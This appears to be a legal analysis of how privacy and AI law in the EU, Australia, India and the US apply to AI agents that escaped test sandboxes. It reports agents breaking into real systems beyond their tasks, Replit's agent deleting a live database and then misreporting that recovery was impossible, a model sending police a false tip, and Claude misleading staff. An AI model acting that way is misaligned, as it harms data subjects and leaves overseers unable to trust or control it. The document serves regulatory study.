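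An authority could consider the developer's handling of the copied data separately from the break-in. In its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU considered each processing operation separately and held that an online shop could be a controller for sending visitors' data to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The transcript of an agent's test may contain whatever the agent read. Once staff have found that data, they decide whether to store, study or delete it, and the company can no longer say that it never chose to process it.

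Anthropic has good reasons to keep its transcripts, because it has to investigate and help the victims. It was also in talks to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to all of them. If the several hundred rows are about people and appear in a transcript, giving METR access would be another disclosure and would need its own legal basis. Removing the rows first would avoid most of this problem.

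Irregular's role is less clear. It ran the test environment and chose the company name that led Claude to a real business, so it might be a joint controller or a processor for Anthropic. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to repair a system, but an authority would still have to work out what each company decided.

This doubt does not apply to the 53 images. ChatGPT users had given them to OpenAI, which already decided how to store and use them, at least for ordinary consumer accounts. Any image of an identifiable person was therefore personal data under OpenAI's control before an agent posted it.

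### Tests in the United States and victims in Europe

Suppose a developer runs a test in California and its agent opens the patient database of a clinic in Hamburg. The clinic has to comply with the GDPR. Under Article 3, whether the developer must also comply depends on its own links with Europe. The article does not mention the location of the hacked computer.

An authority's best argument that the law applies is the rule on establishments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Ireland. Under *Google Spain*, the law can cover processing in California if that processing is inseparable from the European office's activities. An authority would argue that the Irish office sells access to the models, that the developer cannot responsibly sell them without testing them, and that the test is therefore part of the same business. The developer would reply that the Spanish office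 in that case sold the advertising that paid for the search engine, whereas a security test brings in no revenue in Ireland and the people in the clinic's database have no connection to the developer's European customers.

The answer may differ from one model to another. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, so testing it is fairly directly connected with sales in Europe. The connection is much weaker for the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to sell. That model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that most of the processing falls outside European law. An authority might answer that OpenAI does such research to build later products. This is true of almost anything a technology company does, however, and a court may want a closer link.

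The other tests in Article 3 are for companies with no EU establishment, so they are at most a fallback against these three. The developers were not offering goods or services to the people in the victims' databases. The monitoring test is slightly more promising after the British ruling on Clearview, which held that automatic collection can count as monitoring even if no human is watching. But the judges had in mind data that someone might later use to profile people, and an agent that picks up search records while looking for a test answer has no such use for them.

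A small American start-up with no European office could therefore run the same test, copy the clinic's entire database and quite possibly not be subject to the GDPR. The police could still investigate the intrusion, but the clinic would have to deal with the German regulator by itself.

### Who has to report the breach

In most cases the duty to notify falls on the organisation whose systems were entered, because it is the controller of the data in them. Hugging Face, which is based in New York and has an office in Paris, has this duty for its European users. In its July notice, the company said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data and would contact anyone affected. The notice mentioned law enforcement but no data protection authority. SecurityWeek reported that the company had notified both after a breach in 2024.

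The difference doesn't prove that Hugging Face failed to report anything in 2026. It may have told an authority later or without announcing it. Or it may have concluded that reading some search metadata was unlikely to put anyone at risk, in which case it would only have needed to record the breach internally.

Anthropic's victims were in a worse position. Two of them could not have reported the intrusions before 27 July because they did not know about them. If they were subject to the GDPR and the data were personal, their 72 hours to report the breach began when Anthropic told them. They would then have had to explain to a regulator an intrusion from perhaps three months earlier, while Anthropic held most of the evidence.

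This is the practical case for making the developer report as well, and the wording of the GDPR gives it some support. The definition of a personal data breach refers to a breach of security but does not specify whose security. The developer's containment failed, and this led to unauthorised access to personal data. But Article 33 places the duty to report on "the controller", so the developer would have to report only if it is a controller of the data. A processor's duty to notify its controller does not apply, because these developers were not handling the data for their victims.

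The developer's position changes if its agent passes the data on. At Hugging Face, agents running on GPT-5.6 copied some private test material into a public dataset. If the material had been a list of patients, OpenAI's agents would have published it, and Hugging Face and OpenAI might both have had to report the breach. Overlapping reports would be inconvenient, but an unreported breach would be worse.

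The GDPR does not clearly require an outsider whose agent breaks into a system to tell the victim. OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims anyway. A rule requiring this would be more useful than further argument about controllers, because victims cannot protect their customers from a break-in they have not noticed.

OpenAI would have to give notice about the images, as it had to after the ChatGPT leak in 2023. If any image identified people in the EU, OpenAI had to report the incident to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), now its lead authority, unless the incident was unlikely to put those people at risk. A photo of a rash that someone had sent to ask for medical advice would pose a much greater risk than a screenshot of a recipe.

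### Research under the GDPR

The developers could also describe their tests as scientific research, though the GDPR would still apply. The description might fit because the GDPR's introductory text gives that term a broad meaning, which includes technological development and privately funded work.

Article 89 and related provisions relax some rules for researchers. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and store them for longer. In some cases they need not inform each person individually, and national law can limit rights such as access and objection. In return, researchers must have safeguards, especially to keep personal data to a minimum. They still need a legal basis and adequate security, and must report breaches.

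The concessions in Article 89 are for studies that need people's data, such as a hospital's research into a disease, and a hacking test on invented companies needs none. A developer relying on them would have to explain why its research required a real company's database, even though its whole defence is that the agent should never have accessed it.

### The AI Office's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office can act without first finding that personal data was involved. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which apply to the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), a Next Web article based on Euronews reporting.

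Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in a speech on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. Five days earlier she had said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

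*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU, which a data protection authority would also need to know.

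The companies' main defence will probably be the research exemption in Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers have argued that it does not. A plain reading gives their argument some support, because the agents were being tested when they escaped.

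The Commission has several possible answers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before a release were exempt. The exemption also ends when a model reaches the market, so OpenAI would find it harder to rely on for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the internal research model.

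Another, weaker argument is that the exemption does not apply because the agents reached the real world. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which these tests were not supposed to be. The companies may also dispute whether the AI Office can impose fines for the incidents that led to the requests. The duties have applied since August 2025, but all of those incidents happened before the Office could enforce them.

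| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | National data protection authorities | AI Office |
| What it must show | Personal data, a responsible controller or processor, and a link with Europe under Article 3 | A model the Act covers, and a failure to assess or reduce its risks |
| Research | Some rules relaxed, no general exemption | Research and testing before release excluded |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or 2% for security failures | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
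| Position in early December 2026 | No known case | Information requests sent, formal proceedings reportedly in preparation |

The maximum fines are similar, so the main difference is what each regulator has to prove. The AI Office has the more direct case, but it could lose on the research exemption. That would not protect the companies from a data protection authority, because the same article of the AI Act requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, including the GDPR.

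### No known action by a privacy regulator

No data protection authority appears to have opened a case over these incidents. France's CNIL was an obvious candidate to do so, because Hugging Face has an office in Paris, but it had announced nothing by early December. Heaton reported in October that the ICO had approached several developers about agents getting round safeguards, which was the nearest thing to a response. An authority could be making inquiries in private, as the DPC often does.

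The lack of a public case is understandable. Nobody has confirmed that the agents took sensitive information about Europeans, and most of the victims are anonymous. An authority that began with the attack on Hugging Face would have to win disputed points about controllership and Article 3, possibly in a case about only a few search records, so it may prefer to let the AI Office act first.

The drawback of waiting is that the companies hold the facts that would show whether there is a privacy case. The DPC could ask Anthropic whether the several hundred rows were about people, and whether any of those people were in the EU. It could ask OpenAI who sent the 53 images, what the images showed, and whether the company has told those users.

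## Agent incidents outside the GDPR: Australia, India and the United States

European regulators do not know whether most of the agents that escaped from tests read personal data. Authorities in Australia and India have said more about what the agents reached. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government systems but apparently read no records about individuals. In India, agents from more than one developer did read personal data. Neither country's privacy regulator appears to have acted, in Australia because the privacy law covers only personal information and in India because the law's main duties have not yet taken effect.

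### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said it had "scaled the fence", according to *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026).

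Unlike Anthropic's models, this one had no instructions to break into anything. It was doing research that an ordinary user might request, which makes the incident more relevant to agents on the market.

OpenAI's agents also contacted the systems of three other public bodies. The table follows the company's own description.

| Body | What the agents did | Records about individuals |
|---|---|---|
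| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | No patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved settings, logs and information about the website | No individual crime records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved report settings and aggregate survey statistics | No medical records or identifiable survey answers |
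| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls | No medical records |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found the intrusion in the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the intrusion.

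OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), he criticised both the delay and the use of a generic inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had not notified the Institute of Health and Welfare because the agents' activity there "seemed consistent with public access".

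### How much "no evidence" proves

In its September email, OpenAI said it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology and a fuller account. By then it acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggests this may explain the government's alarm.

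One of the company's three assurances was therefore wrong, but the other two may still be right. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, so there may have been no patient records for the model to find. Smalley and Greig say the portal contains private information, which conflicts with the government's account.

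OpenAI's statements also vary in certainty. It says its agents did not access individuals' crime records. It says the same of patient records on the Medicare portal, but adds that its review "to date" has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Albanese was similarly cautious about personal information, while Marles said outright that "no individual's medical data was accessed", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A privacy regulator would want to check these statements against the logs of both OpenAI and Services Australia, since a company's review cannot find access that nobody recorded.

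### Why Australia's breach scheme did not apply

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, which has applied since February 2018 under the Privacy Act 1988. The scheme covers unauthorised access to personal information that an organisation holds, and unauthorised disclosure or loss of that information. If such a breach is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person, the organisation must notify the OAIC and the people affected, unless it acts quickly enough to prevent that harm.

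Australia's Privacy Act defines personal information as information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. Average spending on skin medicines in a Victorian town is not about any individual, so an agent can break into a government server to get that figure without causing a notifiable breach. The intrusion may still be a serious security failure and possibly a crime.

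Statistics can identify people if the groups are small enough. Neighbours might work out who in a village of 80 took a rare medicine if a table showed that one person did, but nobody has suggested that the model retrieved such a table. The credentials are a more realistic concern, because a login in an employee's name could be personal information. But Services Australia would have to notify only if serious harm to the employee was likely, which is doubtful if OpenAI did not share the login and the agency quickly changed it.

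The scheme also places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the information. Services Australia would have had to report a breach of patient records, but the scheme did not require OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the intrusion. An organisation that suspects a notifiable breach has 30 days to assess it and must notify as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to believe one occurred. If OpenAI's email had mentioned patient records, Services Australia could have taken until about 11 October to finish its assessment.

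The OAIC does not appear to have announced an investigation of OpenAI by early December. It can open one on its own initiative, and the Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in Australia. The Act also requires organisations to collect personal information by lawful and fair means, a rule that would fit the case of an agent breaking into a database. But that rule, like the breach scheme, applies only if personal information is involved. The OAIC would also have little authority over the crime bureau and the Victorian health department, which come under state privacy laws.

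Prime Minister Albanese set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether current laws are adequate. The inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

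Parliament questioned OpenAI within two weeks of the announcement. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and described new safeguards. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. A privacy regulator might have ordered similar changes, but OpenAI attributes the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face attack, so Australian pressure may have had little influence on them.

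### India's warning about personal data

The Indian incidents did involve personal data. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response agency, issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which it rated critical and published on its *Advisories* page. The advisory describes several voluntary disclosures by AI developers whose models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation and read business records, "including personal data and confidential material". The agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, using credentials and settings that the organisations had left exposed.

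None of the affected organisations had detected the access. The advisory and The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) both state this, although Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reported that "most" had been unaware. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that an agent with a valid login can reach customer databases without triggering an alarm. Better monitoring might still detect a login that reads unusual records or connects from an unusual location.

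The advisory's account of the disclosures does not name any developer or victim, or give the number of people whose data the agents read. The advisory separately describes criminals who used freely available agent tools to attack Indian organisations for money. Those tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, and organisations that fixed only some of their weaknesses were attacked again within days. These attacks resemble the Spanish case, in which somebody apparently directed the agent, more than they resemble the developers' incidents.

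### Why the cybersecurity agency acted first

India passed a general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023, but is introducing it in stages. In November 2025 the government published the detailed rules and brought into force the definitions and the provisions creating the Data Protection Board of India, which will enforce the Act. Under that timetable, rules on "consent managers", services that let people give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties take effect in May 2027. They include having a lawful basis for using personal data, keeping it secure, reporting breaches and respecting people's rights.

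When CERT-In issued its advisory, the organisations therefore had no duty under the Act to report what the agents had read, and the Board could not fine anyone for it. The older Information Technology Act 2000 lets people claim compensation if a company's negligence with sensitive data causes them a loss. A claimant would have to know that an agent had read their data and prove the loss.

CERT-In already had the power to act, because the same Act of 2000 makes it responsible for responding to cybersecurity incidents and issuing warnings. It can act without showing that personal data was involved, identifying a controller or waiting for a complaint. Under directions it issued in 2022, organisations must report listed incidents, including unauthorised access and data breaches, within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The Indian victims had noticed nothing, so the six-hour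 limit could start only when someone told them. CERT-In calls the developers' disclosures voluntary, which suggests it did not think the rule applied to the developers.

The advisory warns other organisations quickly but does little for the people whose data the agents read. It does not require anyone to tell those people, and CERT-In, whose job is to protect systems, does not decide whether a developer may keep a copy of the data.

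Even after May 2027, it would be partly unclear how the new Act applies. It covers processing within India and processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. Unlike the GDPR, it has no separate rule for monitoring people. If an agent being tested in California copied records from a server in Mumbai, the Board could argue that part of the processing took place in India. The developer might deny that it is a "data fiduciary", the Act's term for a controller. It could also invoke the research exemption, which is much broader than the GDPR's concessions because it removes the processing from the Act altogether. But the research must meet official standards and must need the data, which would be as hard to show as in Europe.

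### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law or federal data protection authority, though separate laws cover areas such as health care, banking and children's data. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, without authorisation from their trainers. A privacy regulator would have little to investigate in either incident. Federal prosecutors could consider the attempted break-in, but the main computer-crime law requires intentional access, so a case would be difficult if the company did not intend what its agent did.

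The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a national privacy regulator. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company that knew its agent was leaking customers' bank details and kept selling it could meet this test. If the company had advertised the agent as secure, the FTC could also call the advertising deceptive. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but a settlement can require the company to stop a practice and to delete data and models trained on that data. A company that breaks the settlement order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

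State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, and around 20 states also have general privacy laws. Every state has a breach-notification law, but these mostly cover listed combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or bank details, so an agent could expose thousands of private conversations without triggering some of the notification laws.

California goes furthest. The California Privacy Protection Agency can audit larger businesses, order them to stop violations and fine them about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation is intentional or involves a child. The total can be large when a violation affects many people. Californians can also sue a business whose poor security exposes certain data, for roughly $100 to $800 each per incident. If a developer's agent took the records of 10,000 people from a shop with weak security, the shop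 could owe them between $1 million and $8 million, even though the agent wasn't the shop's.

### Comparison with Europe

The table gives the general privacy rules in each place. The Indian column describes the law from May 2027.

| | EU | Australia | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a breach notice | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | Any personal data breach | Depends on the state, usually a breach of listed types of data |
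| Deadline | 72 hours to notify the authority | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | Without delay, with details to the Board within 72 hours | Often no fixed number of days; 30 days to tell people in California |
| Power to stop processing | The authority can ban it | The OAIC can order an organisation to stop, but needs a court to enforce the order | The Board can issue binding directions, and the government can block a service after repeated penalties | The FTC and California's agency can issue orders; attorneys general generally go to court |
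| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A$50 million or more, through a court | ₹2.5 billion | No single maximum, often an amount per violation |

Suppose that during a test, a developer's agent reads the names and phone numbers of 5,000 of a clothing shop's customers. The developer tells the shop a month later and promises that it has deleted the data. An EU shop would have 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless it could show that the deletion made any risk unlikely. An Australian shop probably would not have to notify anyone, because serious harm is unlikely. An Indian shop would have to tell the Data Protection Board and all 5,000 customers, however small the risk. Most American states would not require the shop to notify anyone, because their breach laws do not cover a name and phone number alone.

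India's rule would give its Data Protection Board the most complete record of agents' mistakes, but it could also send the Board too many trivial notices. Australia's threshold avoids that problem but leaves small leaks unreported, as would the European Commission's proposal to limit EU notices to high-risk breaches.

In Australia, the maximum penalty for a serious breach of privacy is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot calculate the benefit, it compares the A$50 million with 30% of the company's turnover connected with Australia over the period of the breach or 12 months, whichever is longer. An accidental intrusion during a test has no obvious cash value, so the turnover rule could well apply. A developer with A$500 million in annual Australian sales would then face a maximum of A$150 million. India's limit is fixed, so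 a maximum fine would be a far greater burden for a local start-up than for a global AI company.

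## Which agent failures privacy law can reach, and whether its penalties deter

Australia's privacy law did not cover the Medicare intrusion because the agent apparently read nothing about individuals. The GDPR is also limited to personal data, so how much it covers depends on the kind of failure. The table assumes that the company concerned is subject to the GDPR.

| What the agent does | Does the GDPR apply? | Main duty | What it would miss |
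|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks records | Yes, if they relate to identifiable people | Security (Articles 5 and 32) | Trade secrets and other business data |
| Deletes records | Yes, for personal data, even if no outsider sees them | Security, including the ability to restore data (Article 32) | Lost code, designs and company records |
| Invents facts about a person | Yes, if someone could identify a living person from them | Accuracy (Article 5) | Falsehoods that identify nobody |
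| Makes an unauthorised payment | Only to the personal data used in the payment | Lawfulness and security (Articles 5, 6 and 32) | The lost money |
| Damages systems that hold no personal data | No | None | Everything |
| Deceives its developer | Only if the deception affects how the company handles personal data | Accountability (Article 5) | The deception itself |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it can open, the inferences it may draw, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. Privacy law is strongest on access to data and also covers inferences about people. It applies to tools and actions only where they involve personal data, so it does little about the last three failures in the table.

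### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, described on social media how he had tested Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin he could not use the recovery function, but he recovered the data himself.

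If the GDPR had applied, the executives' records would have been personal data even if they covered only their working lives, but information about the companies alone would not have been. Because Lemkin got the data back, a European company in his position would probably have had to record the breach but would not have been required to report it.

The agent's false answer could have made the breach much worse, because a company that trusted the answer might have given up on data it could still recover. Article 32 requires companies to be able to restore personal data promptly after an incident, so an authority would have good reason to ask why the company relied on the software that had just deleted its database.

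An authority would also ask why an agent doing development work could change live data at all. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never be possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. A customer's public complaints prompted the announcement, though an authority could have demanded the separation under Articles 25 and 32.

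### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false tip through the police website's form, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip named no suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the supposed witness recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page. The page didn't describe the killer.

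The tip therefore probably contained no personal data about a suspect, and the GDPR would not have covered the murder victim because it does not protect the dead. If this had happened in Europe, a privacy regulator would have had little to investigate. A tip that named a neighbour would have been a serious matter, because the accuracy principle would apply and Article 10 restricts the use of data about criminal offences. The privacy group noyb made a complaint of this kind to Norway's data protection authority in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely said that a named man had murdered two of his children.

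Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data, log in, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The model may have obeyed the instruction about personal data and still lied to the police.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and that they criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but only because the website treated it as spam. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal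 tests until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

### Lost money and deception

Some agent failures do not depend on personal data. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at Anthropic's office and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version at *The Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

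Many unauthorised payments also fall outside privacy law. If a company's agent pays a €40,000 invoice twice, it may have handled the supplier's name and bank details correctly both times. The company can ask for its money back, but a data protection authority has no obvious role. But if an agent charges a customer's stored card for something the customer never ordered, it has used the customer's data without a legal basis, and the authority can act.

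Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR among the laws that apply to agents handling invoices and refunds, along with others that depend on the agent's work. Consumer law may be more useful to a customer who has lost money. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that businesses must correct an agent's breaches of consumer law quickly, and that correcting a breach does not excuse it.

Deception is harder still to fit into privacy law. Gardhouse and colleagues say that Claude misled Anthropic's staff during the vending experiment and offered to deliver products in person. Safety researchers would worry about an agent that misleads its developer even if nobody loses anything, because the developer cannot trust what the agent reports about more serious work. An authority could act if, for example, a company relied on an agent's false report that it had deleted customers' data, but the case would concern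 the handling of the data rather than the deception.

### The case for using privacy law

The GDPR already covers ordinary office agents as soon as they handle personal data, and every EU country has an authority that can order changes. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents will not count as high-risk. The Act's research exemption may also exclude some tests.

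An authority also doesn't have to prove that the underlying model is defective. Reed and colleagues describe the GDPR as outcome-based, meaning that the controller must achieve certain results and that, in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant. If an agent attaches a medical note to a hotel booking, the authority can compare what the agent was able to open and send with what the booking required, even if experts disagree about why the agent attached the note.

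The security duties also fit a basic way to make agents safer, which is to limit what they can do. Nannini and colleagues want developers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model, with a separate program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model decides. An attacker could not then defeat the restriction just by persuading the model. The AEPD's rule of 2 has a similar aim.

These limits can protect more than personal data. If a company stops its agent from changing a live customer database, the agent also cannot delete product designs stored there. Most companies keep some personal data in their main systems, so privacy law can indirectly protect a lot of other information.

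### Five objections

The GDPR applies only when data relates to people, however dangerous an agent is. An agent that controls a water pump could cause a flood without processing any personal data. The indirect protection described above covers a database that holds both customer data and designs, but not a pump on a separate system, which needs product safety or infrastructure law.

Another objection is that authorities must prove fault before imposing a fine. They can still order changes without proving it, and a careless decision to give an agent access may be enough to show negligence. Reed and colleagues think the GDPR's seemingly absolute duties amount in practice to a duty of "due diligence". They reason that companies that follow a regulator's published guidance can often expect no more than an order to correct a failure, and that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties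 for isolated mistakes when no system can prevent all of them.

They are probably right about isolated mistakes, but this weaker duty could still make agents safer. A company has a reason to follow detailed guidance on access and testing if it expects lenient treatment for doing so. Guidance too vague to require anything would be a problem, and so would letting a company point to its written policies while it ignores repeated failures.

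Delay is a more serious problem. By the time Italy fined OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company had released several newer models. Emergency orders are faster but temporary. A slow decision can still be useful if it concerns an agent's access to email or payments, because developers replace their models every few months but often connect the new ones to the same accounts.

Authorities may also lack the staff and technical skill to investigate agents. After interviewing staff of the national authorities, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in 2024 that shortages of money and people, including technical experts, were widespread. Reed and colleagues suggest that only the major AI providers may have enough expertise to analyse risks across the whole system, and that regulation might require them to do it. Companies with a stake in the answer would then decide what counts as a risk, so authorities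 would need a way to check their work.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect the AI Act's regulators to have the same shortage, so the shortage is not a reason to prefer that law. Privacy cases may need less expertise. An investigator can see that a booking agent had access to the whole company's mail without understanding how its model works. Explaining why an agent evaded a security test is much harder, and few authorities could do it without help.

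Finally, the duties may fall on the wrong organisation, such as Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents entered its systems, or a small shop that cannot inspect the agent it rents. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues think the law already has many of the necessary duties but assigns them to roles that do not match how companies build and run agents.

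Article 32 applies directly to processors as well as controllers. If Replit had hosted Lemkin's database as his processor under the GDPR, an authority could have examined Replit's own security. Article 28 also requires controllers to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and to sign contracts that allow audits. Reed and colleagues point to British financial regulation, where similar requirements led technology suppliers to offer special terms to banks.

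A bank can demand such terms, but a florist with three employees will have to accept the standard contract. The authority should therefore start with the supplier when one supplier's fault affects thousands of small customers. The authority still cannot use Article 32 against a developer that never handled the data, even if the developer knew about the fault.

### Safety logs and data minimisation

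Companies need logs for accountability, but the logs can themselves intrude on people's privacy. Jenkins and colleagues call this conflict a traceability paradox. Their paper came out of a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, and one co-author works at the Dutch authority. They give the example of a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake. Investigators must be able to reconstruct its actions, but the log may contain patients' most intimate information.

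The 2026 test incidents show why logs are worth keeping. Anthropic found its earliest intrusion months later by searching old transcripts, which it would have lost if it had deleted them after 60 days. Keeping test logs does little harm to privacy when the people in them are invented, as they usually should be. Deciding whether to keep logs is much harder when an agent reads real patients' letters.

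The GDPR does not stop a company from logging an AI agent's conversations to detect dangerous behaviour, which is a legitimate purpose. Data minimisation limits the logs to the personal data necessary for that purpose. The company also has to explain why it needs each kind of data, who can read it and when it will delete it. It can't keep every conversation forever in case a researcher finds it useful, or freely train its next model on logs it collected for safety.

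The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. So a company can't solve the problem by keeping no logs.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping logs in layers, restricting access by role, using cryptography to detect tampering, and setting different deletion dates for routine data and evidence. They would judge a system by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected people can each get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

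Suppose an insurer has an agent that handles 10,000 claims a day. It could apply their ideas as follows.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can read it | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Time, tool, permission used, type of data and result, with a code in place of the customer's name | Safety and security staff | After 12 months |
| Full content | Messages, documents and the agent's outputs, encrypted | Two named investigators acting together | After 30 days |
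| Incident evidence | Full content of the tasks connected with an alert | The investigation team and, on request, the authority | When the investigation and any legal case end |

With this system, the insurer could still discover in November that the agent had sent an unusual number of files in May, but it could read those files only if an alert had preserved them. Some faults are visible only in the content, such as an agent gradually becoming ruder to customers with foreign names.

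A random sample would help with some of these. If the insurer kept the full content of 1% of tasks for a year, it would store 100 tasks a day instead of 10,000. A fault affecting one task in 1,000 occurs ten times a day, so it would appear in the sample about once every ten days. A fault affecting one task in 100,000 would appear only about once every 1,000 days, so the insurer would probably miss it. Sampling therefore reduces the conflict mainly for common faults, and the rare ones may be the most dangerous.

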